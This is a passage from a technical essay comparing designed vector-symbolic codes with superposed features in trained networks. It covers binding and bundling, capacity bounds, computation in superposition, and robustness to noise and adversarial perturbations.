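The symbols in the record H contain only +1 and −1, but some coordinates of H itself are 3 or −3. Multiplying a vector by H twice therefore scales some of its coordinates by 9 instead of restoring it. To avoid this, many systems keep only the sign of each coordinate after bundling. The result is again a vector of +1 and −1, which takes one bit per coordinate and can serve as an exact key.

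Taking the sign of H makes a single filler only slightly harder to read. At each coordinate, the sign of H matches currency ⊙ dollar unless both of the other pairs have the opposite sign, which happens a quarter of the time. "Dollar" therefore scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 1. The spread for unrelated symbols also falls, from 0.017 to 0.01, so "dollar" is now 50 standard deviations above zero instead of 58. Unbinding still works because multiplying by a vector of signs gives the same result before or after taking the sign.

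Taking the sign of a bundle discards how much of each vector it contains. If a bundle contains a twice and b once, 2a + b has the sign of a at every coordinate, so taking the sign returns exactly a and loses b. Before the sign is taken, subtracting "currency ⊙ dollar" from H leaves exactly the other two pairs, but this is no longer possible afterwards. In bundles of an even number of vectors, some coordinates also add up to zero and must be assigned random signs.

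Taking the sign also makes the order of addition matter. If five vectors are bundled before the sign is taken, each scores 0.375. If three are bundled and the sign is taken, then the other two are added and the sign is taken again, the first three score 0.25 and the last two 0.5. Someone reading the second vector could easily conclude that the last two items had been given more weight, when they had only been added later. Angioli and colleagues advise postponing this kind of rounding until the final step. If a system can't postpone it because it has to update a running history after every new item, the newest item always counts for as much as everything before it combined, and older items fade.

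### Records inside records

Since a record has the same length as a symbol, it can fill a role in another record. In Multiply-Add-Permute this needs some care. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Cara, and someone stores this as

name ⊙ Ann + mother ⊙ (name ⊙ Beth + mother ⊙ (name ⊙ Cara)).

When we multiply out the last term, it contains mother ⊙ mother, which is +1 everywhere and drops out. This leaves name ⊙ Cara on the same level as name ⊙ Ann. If we ask for the name, "Ann" and "Cara" both score about 1, and nothing in the vector shows which of them is the grandmother. Different roles can also get mixed up because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For example, mother ⊙ father equals father ⊙ mother, so a person's mother's father and father's mother would share a single slot.

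Permutation solves this problem. If the makers apply the shift ρ to each inner record before binding it, the second "mother" becomes ρ(mother), which no longer cancels the first. The two kinds of grandparent also get different codes, since mother ⊙ ρ(father) differs from father ⊙ ρ(mother). To find the grandmother's name, the reader multiplies by "mother", undoes the shift, repeats both steps, and then multiplies by "name". "Cara" scores 1 give or take 0.014, as "dollar" did in the flat record. The reader has to know that the makers used a shift and where they applied it.

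Every item at every level adds crosstalk. Suppose Mary's record holds her name and, under "home", a shifted copy of H. Reading the currency of Mary's home then produces three noise terms instead of two. Taking the sign at each level is worse, because the losses multiply. With three pairs per level, the answer scores 0.5 at the first level, 0.25 at the second and 0.125 at the third.

Alternatively, the system can store H in its codebook under a name of its own. After unbinding "home", it cleans up the noisy copy of H to recover the original, then continues without the noise from Mary's record. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, recommends this for any structure too big for one vector, and compares it to what psychologists call chunking. The codebook then grows whenever the system stores a chunk, so anyone auditing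 the system would need the current version rather than the list its makers wrote at the start.

Binding still leaves some descriptions ambiguous. In Gayler's example, a little star next to a red one is encoded as little ⊙ star + red ⊙ star, which equals (little + red) ⊙ star, and that is also how one would encode a single star that is both little and red. To keep two objects apart, each description needs its own label. The label can be a new random vector from the codebook, which is easy to read. Gayler prefers to compute it by permuting the description, so that nobody has to invent labels. With a computed label, the reader must already know or guess part of the description to unbind the rest, and two identical stars would still get identical vectors. Only the doubled size of the sum would show that there were two stars, and taking the sign would erase that difference.

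### What the makers settle in advance

The makers of a vector-symbolic code determine its codebook, its recipe of bindings, bundles and shifts, and its error statistics. The codebook is much less useful without the recipe. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* explains that a reader who doesn't know which symbols went into a product has to compare it with all possible products, and their number grows exponentially with the number of factors. A codebook of 1,000 symbols allows about 500,000 different pairs and 166 million different triples.

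Because the makers draw the vectors at random, they can calculate how often clean-up will pick the wrong symbol before they store anything. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) explain the calculation in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. The coordinates are independent and all have the same distribution, so each score is a sum of many independent terms. The score is therefore close to normally distributed, and the makers can calculate its mean and spread, and from these the error rate. The 0.014 and 0.017 above illustrate this on a small scale. For a learned code, one has to measure the error rates, and they may change with the inputs.

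One can often explain failures of the algebra in the same way. In the 2009 tutorial, Kanerva turns a rule of inference into a vector by multiplying its conclusion by its premises. Applied to new people, the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother gives the right answer. The rule that a brother's brother is a brother fails. Given that a is b's brother and b is c's, its strongest answer is that b is c's brother, which was one of the premises. Multiplying out the vectors shows that, because the premises and the conclusion use the same relation, part of the rule cancels to +1 everywhere and copies the premises into the answer. It is hard to imagine getting such a complete diagnosis from a trained network.

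Kleyko and colleagues write of the "remarkable transparency" of these codes compared with traditional neural networks. That seems a fair description of the records, but whether a whole system is also transparent depends on how the symbols get into them.

### What they leave open

The algebra doesn't determine which symbols the designers should include. If they included "currency" but forgot "exchange rate", the code would work just as well on the symbols it had. Random vectors also don't encode how symbols relate to each other, so "dollar" is no closer to "peso" than to "duck".

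Designers can give symbols similar vectors when they know how similar the symbols should be, as with numbers. A thermometer code, for example, represents a value between 0 and 100 by setting that percentage of the coordinates to −1, starting from the first, and the rest to +1. The vectors for 30 and 32 then score 0.96 against each other, and those for 0 and 100 score −1. Angioli and colleagues bind vectors of this kind to a random role for each column of a data table. But similar vectors are easier to confuse. With m = 10,000 and the same amount of crosstalk, the margin between neighbouring whole numbers, measured in standard deviations, is about a seventh of the margin between unrelated symbols. The error statistics are therefore as simple as in the country record only when the symbols are unrelated.

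Some raw data comes with ready-made symbols, such as the letters in text. Kanerva and colleagues had a program identify 21 European languages from written text. They gave random vectors of 10,000 signs to the 26 letters and the space. For every run of three letters, the program shifted the first letter's vector twice and the second's once, then multiplied all three together. It added up these products over about a million characters of text to make each language's profile. It then made a profile of each test sentence in the same way and chose the language with the most similar profile, which was correct for 97.3 per cent of 21,000 sentences. The whole run took less than eight minutes on a laptop and needed only one pass through the data. We know exactly how each profile was made. The method worked because the text was already divided into letters and because letter patterns are enough to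 tell languages apart.

Word meanings are harder, but they can also be built from random vectors. In random indexing, each document gets a vector of 10,000 coordinates, with twenty 1s in random places and zeros elsewhere. A word's vector is the sum of the vectors of the documents it occurs in, counted once per occurrence, so words that occur in the same documents end up with similar vectors. A variant with both positive and negative entries did nearly as well as latent semantic analysis, an established statistical method. Although these vectors come from data, every step in making them is a known addition. A reader can therefore link a word to the documents behind it, but not to features such as "is a currency", because nobody put those in the codebook.

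Images and sounds don't come divided into units. Greff and colleagues call dividing raw input into meaningful entities the segregation problem, and stress that what counts as an object depends on the context and the task. A tree may be one object to a hiker and thousands to a botanist. Even when the objects are given, the system still has to decide which of them to bind to which roles. Gayler noted that a circuit for one fixed template was trivial to build, but that no architecture at the time could vary the structure to suit the input.

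In practice, people often use a trained network for this work. For a robot that had to recognise places, Schlegel and colleagues ran camera images through a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, and built their vectors from its output. The roles and combination rules in such a system are as readable as those in the country record. But the fillers come from a learned code, so a reader who unbinds one perfectly still has to find out what it means.

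## How much each kind of code can hold

The country record held three pairs in 10,000 coordinates, far below its limit. That limit depends on what one counts, and researchers use "capacity" for at least three counts, which grow at very different rates with the number of dimensions m.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows fastest with dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) applies the earlier bound on a single pair of random-sign vectors to all pairs among N vectors. The chance that any overlap exceeds μ is at most N² exp(−mμ²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, one can therefore draw about 2,800 vectors and be 99 per cent sure that no overlap exceeds 0.1. In 8,192 dimensions, the number rises to about 78 million.

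The number of items a reader can recover from one vector grows much more slowly than the number of directions, roughly in proportion to m. The number of new features that a layer of m neurons can compute from stored ones lies between the two, and under fairly general assumptions it grows no faster than m². Treating the number of directions as the number of readable items makes both kinds of code seem to hold far more than they can.

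### The limit for one bundle

Suppose someone bundles k of the N symbols in a codebook of random-sign vectors, and the reader counts a symbol as present if its score is above ½.

If the symbol is absent, its score is a sum of km random signs divided by m. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, n independent random signs add up to t or more with a chance of at most exp(−t²/(2n)). Here n is km, and the sum has to reach m/2 to cause an error, so

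chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−(m/2)²/(2km)) = exp(−m/(8k)).

A symbol that is present adds exactly 1 to its own score. The other k − 1 items would have to pull the score down by ½, which is slightly less likely than a false alarm. Since the reader could misread any of the N symbols, the chance of at least one error is at most N exp(−m/(8k)). To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

m = 8k ln(N/δ).

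With 4,096 dimensions, 3,000 symbols and a 1 per cent chance of error, this guarantees 40 items. The size of the codebook matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. With a million symbols the guarantee is 27 items, and with a billion it is 20.

However, the figure of 40 comes from a case that doesn't suit a random code. Three thousand symbols would fit into 4,096 dimensions with one coordinate each, and one could then read any number of them together without error. A random code's crosstalk is only worth accepting when there are more symbols than dimensions, or when the designers don't know how many symbols they will eventually need.

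The guarantee is also somewhat cautious, because the same vector holds about 50 items if we treat the scores as normally distributed. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives almost the same formula for random directions of unit length and graded values up to 1. A width of 2k ln(2N/δ)/ε² is enough to keep the error in every reading to at most ε. In simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions, the normal approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

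Raising the threshold above ½ reduces the number of dimensions needed. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact constants for vectors with normally distributed coordinates, in the limit of large codebooks and large sets. With a threshold of ½, the required width approaches 8k ln N, so the factor of 8 in the proof is necessary at that threshold. But absent symbols far outnumber present ones, so the worst false score is further from 0 than the worst true score is from 1. A higher threshold balances the two risks and lowers the width to about 2k ln N when the codebook is vastly larger than the set. The reduction is smaller when the difference in size is less extreme. If N is k⁴, for example, the width falls from 32k ln k to 18k ln k.

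Records like the country record are easier to read than sets, because each role has exactly one filler and the reader only has to pick the highest score. Frady and colleagues analysed this task for sequences, where each position holds one symbol. The right symbol's score is on average 1 higher than each wrong symbol's, whereas in a set it is only ½ above the threshold. Comparing two noisy scores instead of one score with a fixed threshold cancels half of this advantage. The chance that a given wrong symbol wins is at most ½ exp(−m/(4k)), where the exponent is twice that of the earlier bound. For 4,096 dimensions and 3,000 symbols, this allows 63 items with a 1 per cent chance of any error.

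In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) write the codebook as a matrix of random signs, and a bundle as that matrix times a list of zeros and ones marking which symbols are present. This is the toy model's equation h = Wf, with a random W instead of a trained one. Writing bundles this way lets them use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which such random matrices nearly preserve lengths and dot products. For testing whether a single symbol is present, they again get a width of order k log(N/δ).

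Comparing two bundles takes more dimensions than reading the items in one. Clarkson and colleagues need a number of dimensions proportional to the product of the two sets' sizes to count exactly how many items the sets share. In 4,096 dimensions, the crosstalk between two unrelated bundles of ten items has a typical size of √(10 × 10/4,096), or 0.16, so rounding the dot product nearly always gives the right count. For two bundles of 40 items, the crosstalk is typically 0.63 and rounding often fails, although each bundle can still be read item by item.

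### One readout for every combination

The guarantee of 40 items applies to a set chosen without looking at the codebook. Suppose a system stores a million bundles with one codebook, and its makers want to be 99 per cent sure that all of them are readable. Each bundle's chance of failing can then be at most 1 in 100 million, which lowers the guarantee to 19 items.

The strictest version of this demand is that every possible set of k symbols be readable. The logarithm of the number of such sets is roughly k ln(N/k), so the formula gives a width of about 8k² ln(N/k). The width now grows roughly with k² instead of k. The table lists how many items each version guarantees in 4,096 dimensions, with a 1 per cent chance of any error.

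| Symbols in the codebook | One set chosen in advance | Every set at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 40 | 7 |
| 1 million | 27 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 4 |

Crosstalk from k items in m dimensions stays near √(k/m) only because most of it cancels. Someone who knows the codebook can pick k items that all raise the same reading. Their overlaps, each about 1/√m, then add up to about k/√m. Keeping that below ½ takes at least 4k² dimensions.

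Arranging the directions more carefully helps only up to a point. By the Welch bound, any N directions in m dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))), which is close to 1/√m when N is much larger than m. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the arrangements that meet this bound, called equiangular tight frames. The toy model's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, are a small example. In a frame with more than m + 1 directions, at most one direction has overlaps that are mostly positive or mostly negative. So for nearly every feature, an adversary can find many others that push its reading the same way.

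The Welch bound isn't enough by itself, because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues give a proof that covers this case. It starts with the table of dot products between every readout direction and every feature direction. All these directions lie in m dimensions, so the table has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each readout has to detect its own feature. Such a table can have low rank only if some of its other entries are large, so every sizeable group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then shows there are enough of these pairs for at least one readout to have 2k interfering features. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction, and when those k are present together, the error exceeds ε.

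For sets that are small relative to the codebook, the width must therefore be at least of order k² log(N/k)/log k for any choice of the two sets of directions. A width of order k² log N is enough for random vectors, so the lower and upper bounds are close.

On-off features need fewer dimensions than graded ones, because a threshold can ignore errors that would spoil a graded reading. By Vompa's formula, reading a value to within 0.1 takes 25 times as many dimensions as telling 0 from 1. But Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same quadratic lower bound for on-off features with thresholds, and adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this bound either.

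The two laws differ in which sets of features must be readable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show this using the same ReLU readout and on-off features for both. If the features appear independently at random, the readout works for up to about m/log N of them. If it must work for every set, the limit is about √m, even for an equiangular frame.

A better decoder also avoids the quadratic law. Sparse optimisation finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would still produce the observed vector. For suitable codes, including random ones, this exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values when the width is of order k log(N/k). The vector therefore contains the information, but a single linear map can't extract it. The decoder has to solve a new optimisation problem for each vector, usually in many steps, whereas a linear readout takes one dot product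 per feature.

Vompa points out that transformers can in principle run iterative decoders of this kind, so a trained network might use features that are packed too densely for a linear probe to read. There may be less to gain for typical sets, though. Li and colleagues note that the Lasso, a common form of sparse optimisation, needs about 2k ln N dimensions when the codebook is much larger than the set, which is no better than a well-placed threshold.

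Neither law fits a trained network exactly. The linear law assumes that nobody chose the set of features based on the directions. A designed code meets this assumption because its directions are drawn at random, unless someone with access to the codebook picks the inputs. In a trained network, the directions and the combinations of features come from the same data, so familiar inputs could well be easier to read than the linear law predicts, while an attacker might find inputs close to the worst case.

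### Storing features and computing new ones

A vector can store "is in French" and "is about tax law" as two features. For the next layer to have a feature for French tax law, some neuron must also compute the logical AND of the two, activating only when both are present. Most of the theory of computing with overlapping features concerns ANDs of pairs.

The simplest method adds the readings of the two features and applies a threshold between 1 and 2. Li and colleagues calculated that, with N equal to k⁴, the stored vector needs 50k ln k dimensions for this to work on all pairs at once. Reading the features one by one needs 18k ln k, so recovering the features first and combining them afterwards takes fewer dimensions.

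These figures depend on what counts as success. In one of the simulated settings, all 4,096 trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹. The average is so high because, in very rare trials, a single unusually large reading causes errors in an enormous number of pairs.

This method also needs a separate neuron for every pair, or about 500 billion neurons for a million features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how pairs can share neurons. Each neuron reads from a small random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons that read from both French and tax law shows whether both are present. If they are, every one of these neurons fires. If only French is present, a few may still fire because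 a third feature in their subset is present, but this is rare when features are sparse, so the average stays close to zero.

When the input features overlap too, this takes about √N neurons, times powers of log N, so m neurons can make on the order of m⁴ ANDs readable. The result describes growth in the limit and is not an estimate for a real network. Shi and colleagues point out that even in the easier version, where each input has its own coordinate, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

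Hänni and colleagues also proved that all the pairwise ANDs are linearly readable from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe for French tax law could therefore succeed on a layer that never learned the concept and doesn't use it.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive a limit of order m²/log m on the number of ANDs, q, that a network with m neurons per layer can compute. The limit applies if the network must be able to compute any list of q ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. There are at least q! such lists, since q different ANDs can be put in q! orders, so the weights need about q log₂ q bits to distinguish them. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed precision has on the order of m² bits in its weights. So q log q can be at most of order m², and q at most of order m²/log m. For 4,096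 neurons, this is 1.4 million times an unknown constant.

This limit doesn't contradict the m⁴ figure from Hänni and colleagues, because their network always makes the same ANDs readable and its weights don't have to specify which ones. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to a whole family of tasks, not to any single function. It seems more relevant than m⁴ to a trained network, which has to learn which combinations matter and pass them to particular places in the next layer.

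The argument holds for any system controlled by parameters, whether or not it has neurons, so it also applies to designed codes. Binding can produce a vector for any pair of symbols without training, but the designers still have to specify which pairs the system should act on, and that specification takes just as many bits.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit. It computes q ANDs without error using about √q log q neurons, provided at most two input features are present at once. Allowing k features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log N. At k = 10, k × 2ᵏ alone is over 10,000. They report that a follow-up study found one of the network's techniques, a separate but overlapping channel for each output, in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

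Errors accumulate when a network computes over many layers, because each layer starts from slightly wrong readings and passes on worse ones. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers between the computing layers and can then imitate logical circuits about m^1.5 wide. Adler and Shavit use thresholding to restore exact zeros and ones after each stage, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links their near-quadratic capacity to this step. Shi and colleagues doubt that exact readouts alone explain the difference in capacity, because the two constructions solve different tasks, and they describe the published argument for the m^1.5 result as a proof sketch. In a vector-symbolic system, clean-up corrects the accumulating errors.

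### What a learned code can gain

A random code treats all its symbols alike. But training can adjust the overlap between each pair of symbols, so one might expect a learned code to hold much more, though how much more depends on what there is to fit.

Spreading the directions more evenly achieves little for typical sets. In a random code, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs add up to about N(N − 1)/m, and no arrangement can bring this below N(N − m)/m. Perfect spreading therefore halves the total when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but removes only 1 per cent when there are a hundred times as many. It does more to improve guarantees that hold for every set. Equiangular frames exist only for certain numbers of vectors, but in 4,096 dimensions one would allow a threshold to separate every set of up to 32 items, while the guarantee for a random code covers only between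 four and seven. A designed code could have this advantage too, because it comes from geometry and needs no data.

Training can also give more room to the features that matter most. Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, measure a feature's share of the space by comparing its squared length with its overlaps with other features. The share is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, and the shares can't add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random code for a million symbols uses almost all of that total but gives each symbol only about 0.004 of a dimension. In Scherlis and colleagues' simplified model, as in the toy networks, importance determines which features get a dimension of their own. Sharing dimensions helps only if the features are heavy-tailed enough, which for on-off features means that each is present less than about 21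 per cent of the time.

A code can also exploit which features occur together. Features that never occur together can overlap heavily without harm, and overlap can even help when features usually occur together. If "Christmas" and "December" point in similar directions, each raises the other's reading, which is correct on most texts.

When the data has no such structure, learning a code may bring no gain. Frady and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates its state as each new item arrives, to store sequences of random symbols. The network learned both its code and its readout, but did no better than the random codes of vector-symbolic architectures. This is only one task, but the result is what we would expect if a learned code's advantage comes from the statistics of its inputs. Language has a lot of such structure, so the gain there could be large, though none of these results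 shows how large.

A code fitted to common combinations will do worse on rare ones. In Vompa's example, a text about Christmas in July lacks the usual companion feature, and the reading for "December" may rise even though the text never mentions December. The random code would be as reliable on this text as on any other with the same number of features.

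## What noise and damage do to each code

The capacity limits assume that a vector reaches the reader intact, so crosstalk is the only source of error. In practice, the vector may pick up random noise, lose precision when a system rounds it to save memory, or lose coordinates to faulty hardware. An attacker may also change it, usually by changing the input it came from. The effects of random damage mostly cancel out over a long vector, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. We should therefore expect a code to tolerate accidental damage much better than attacks.

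### Flipped and missing coordinates

The country record holds three pairs in 10,000 coordinates. If a fault flips the signs of 30 per cent of those coordinates, the score for "dollar" falls from 1 to 0.4, because 70 per cent of the coordinates now count in favour and 30 per cent against. The spread of scores for unrelated symbols doesn't change, because random terms are still random after their signs are flipped. In a codebook of 1,000 symbols the best wrong score is still about 0.06, so clean-up still returns "dollar". With 45 per cent of the signs flipped, the right answer scores 0.1 and clean-up starts to make occasional mistakes. At 50 per cent the record can't be read. A reader who expects damage has to lower the threshold for accepting an answer, since the 0.5 that suits an intact record would reject a correct answer that scores 0.4.

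Missing coordinates do even less harm. Losing 90 per cent of the coordinates is equivalent to building the record with only 1,000, and "dollar" would still be about 18 standard deviations above zero.

The score falls gradually because every coordinate carries a little of every symbol, so only the number of damaged coordinates matters. By contrast, in Thorpe's local code for sixteen coloured shapes, losing one neuron leaves one stimulus with no representation. The dense code for the same shapes uses all sixteen patterns, so flipping a single neuron always turns one stimulus into another. The country record tolerates damage because it uses 10,000 coordinates for three pairs, and a vector filled close to its limit tolerates much less.

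In 2023, Errahmouni Barkam, Jeon and colleagues, in *Hyperdimensional Computing for Resilient Edge Learning*, flipped random bits in the stored parameters of two image classifiers, a small convolutional network and a hyperdimensional classifier. The hyperdimensional classifier encodes each image as a designed vector and compares it with one stored vector per class. It lost far less accuracy than the network, with an advantage of up to 90 per cent. Part of the reason is probably that flipping one bit of a stored number can change a network's weight enormously, while in the hyperdimensional classifier it can only reverse one of thousands of equally important signs.

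### Simple decoders under heavy noise

Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to each coordinate of a bundle of k items raises the variance of the crosstalk from (k − 1)/m to (k − 1 + σ²)/m. For a decoder that takes one dot product per symbol, this has the same effect as adding σ² more items to the bundle, so noise as strong as the bundle itself halves the number of items the decoder can read.

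Decoders that try to remove crosstalk can read more items when there is no noise. Kleyko and colleagues tested whether that advantage survives noise. They stored sequences in vectors of 500 coordinates, using codebooks of 5, 15 and 100 symbols and shifts to mark each symbol's position. Each sequence carried half a bit per coordinate, or about 108, 64 and 38 symbols for the three codebook sizes respectively. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength and averaged over twenty random codebooks, with ten sequences for each.

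Under very strong noise, every decoder performed at chance. As the noise weakened, the simplest decoder, which picks the codebook entry with the largest dot product, was the first to beat chance with the smaller codebooks. A decoder that starts the same way but then subtracts its most confident matches one by one equalled or beat the elaborate hybrid, which had been among the best without noise. With 100 symbols, the decoders hardly differed during this transition. Once the noise was weak, each decoder returned to its noiseless accuracy, and the elaborate ones were again the most accurate.

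Elaborate decoders gain their advantage by removing crosstalk, which is only a small part of the error under heavy noise. If the noise has four times the variance of the crosstalk, removing all the crosstalk would reduce the typical error by only 11 per cent. Removing it would also require good first guesses about which symbols are in the vector, because subtracting a symbol that isn't there adds an item instead of removing one. Sparse optimisation has a related problem, since a very noisy vector isn't close to the sum of any short list of symbols.

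Kleyko and colleagues still conclude that in every scenario some other decoder beat the simplest one. But the simplest decoder needs the least computation and has nothing to tune, so it is a sensible choice when the noise is heavy or its strength is unknown.

### Rounding

In a second experiment, Kleyko and colleagues limited each coordinate to whole numbers between −κ and κ, with κ ranging from 1 to 511, which takes roughly 2 to 10 bits per coordinate. Most of the range of an exact sum is unnecessary. For example, a sum of 100 random signs has a typical size of 10 and rarely exceeds 30, so a limit of 31 loses almost nothing. Most decoders came close to their full performance once κ was large enough.

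The exceptions were decoders that subtract all their other guesses before revising each one. They did worse than the same decoders without subtraction, because a clipped vector is no longer the sum of its items. At κ = 1, decoders that read each position in a single pass did best. They can still read about 64 per cent (2/π) as many items from a large bundle after rounding that keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

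Besides signs and exact sums, a code can use a limited number of angles. Angioli and colleagues found that these modular composite codes hold more than binary or low-precision integer vectors, and that they hold nearly as much as codes with unrestricted angles while using much less memory. Across 123 classification datasets, they could match the accuracy of binary codes with as little as a quarter of the memory.

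Angioli and colleagues cite earlier work on the fault tolerance of vector-symbolic codes in general, and some of it may not fully apply here. With sixteen angles stored as ordinary four-bit numbers, flipping the first bit turns a coordinate by 180 degrees, while flipping the last turns it by 22.5 degrees. If 1 per cent of all bits flip, the score of a stored vector falls by 3 to 4 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for a binary code. This loss is small, but a code that matches a binary code with fewer coordinates also has fewer over which to average the damage.

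### Perturbations that add up

An attacker can do far more with a much smaller change. Take a network that stores 409,600 features in 4,096 dimensions, so that there are 100 features for every dimension. The typical overlap between two directions is 1/64. An attacker who wants to raise one reading can nudge every feature slightly, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with the target and in proportion to its size. If the nudges form a list of total length ρ, the reading changes by ρ times the square root of the summed squared overlaps, which is about

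ρ√(N/m).

Here √(N/m) is 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can raise the reading by about 1, enough to make an absent feature look fully present. That perturbation changes each coordinate by less than 0.0002 on average. A random perturbation of the same length would change the reading by about 0.0016.

By this formula, the squared error that an attacker can cause grows in proportion to N/m, the number of features per dimension. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model's vulnerability to the worst perturbation rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they produced superposition by making the inputs sparser, so the networks they compared also had different inputs. They also acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a network) that don't involve superposition.

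In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. A linear layer compressed the input into m numbers, and a second layer used these to compute a score for each class. Because a fixed rule determined the correct label, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed that label or only the network's answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label did not.

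The most damaging perturbation changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its class direction overlaps with the difference between the target class's direction and the true class's. Standard attacks, which follow the gradient of the network's loss without using this formula, found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities to the predicted ones between 0.92 and 0.97.

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, training made the class directions orthogonal. In 1,000 attempts, no attack succeeded at any perturbation size the researchers tried. Any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct label. With fewer dimensions than classes, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

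| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't fully explain these results, because the score was still 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions but fell to 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two dimensions.

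The evidence from image classifiers is less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer that sorts small pictures into ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Attacks can therefore succeed without crowding in that layer, although features may still be crowded in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

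Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They got their main new evidence by reversing the experiment. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average overlap as the robust one.

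Gorton and Lewis had to rely on a proxy for superposition in a real network. They trained SAEs on versions of an image classifier, ResNet18, that had been hardened against attacks to different degrees. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the hardened versions more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but hardening may also make a network ignore fine detail, and activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

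Even in the toy networks, the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain vulnerability. It dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, perhaps because the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk within a pair, so an attacker cannot use one feature to fake the other. The hardened networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. If Gorton and Lewis are right that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, making a network robust would mean giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

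### Do designed codes escape?

The formula ρ√(N/m) does not depend on training. A random codebook with 100 symbols per dimension has the same summed squared overlaps as a learned one, and an attacker who could nudge every symbol's weight would have the same tenfold leverage.

The difference is in what an attacker can change. If a system accepts only whole symbols, an attacker can't add a ten-thousandth of each and has to find whole symbols that overlap with the target. With a million symbols in 4,096 dimensions, the eight that overlap most with a given target would together typically add more than ½ to its score, so a reader using ½ as its threshold would report the target even though it isn't there. Finding those eight requires the codebook, so publishing it for auditors also helps attackers.

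Another advantage of designed codes is clean-up, which removes any perturbation too weak to change which symbol is the closest match. Gorton and Lewis point out that in a trained network, an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer and let the errors build up. An attack on one codebook's overlaps should also fail against a codebook drawn independently. Stevinson and colleagues found that 98 per cent of attacks transferred between toy networks when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features the same way, but only 5 per cent did when the arrangements were unrelated.

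These advantages apply to systems that receive symbols. Hyperdimensional classifiers usually receive images, sounds or text, and their record with these inputs is poor. Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, built a classifier for handwritten digits with random vectors for the 784 pixel positions and graded vectors for the brightness levels. It bound each position to its brightness, bundled the results and compared the signs of the bundle with one stored vector per digit. The attacker could see only the predicted label and the distance to each digit's vector. The attack repeatedly altered images, kept the changes that worked best, and fooled the classifier on 78 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. In one case, changing nine pixels made the classifier label a 6 as a 2.

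A more likely reason than crowding is that the classifier merged all the training images of a digit into a single vector, which left many images close to the boundary between two digits. It had far more coordinates than pixel positions, so crowding is probably not the main reason. Even without an attack, about 15 per cent of test images were almost always misclassified, and for another 15 per cent the answer could depend on random tie-breaking. In *Testing and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Hyperdimensional Computing*, Ma, Rosing and Jiao also describe such classifiers as vulnerable to minor perturbations. Zhang, Wang and Jiao extended the attacks from images and audio to text in *Adversarial Attack on Hyperdimensional Computing-based NLP Applications*.

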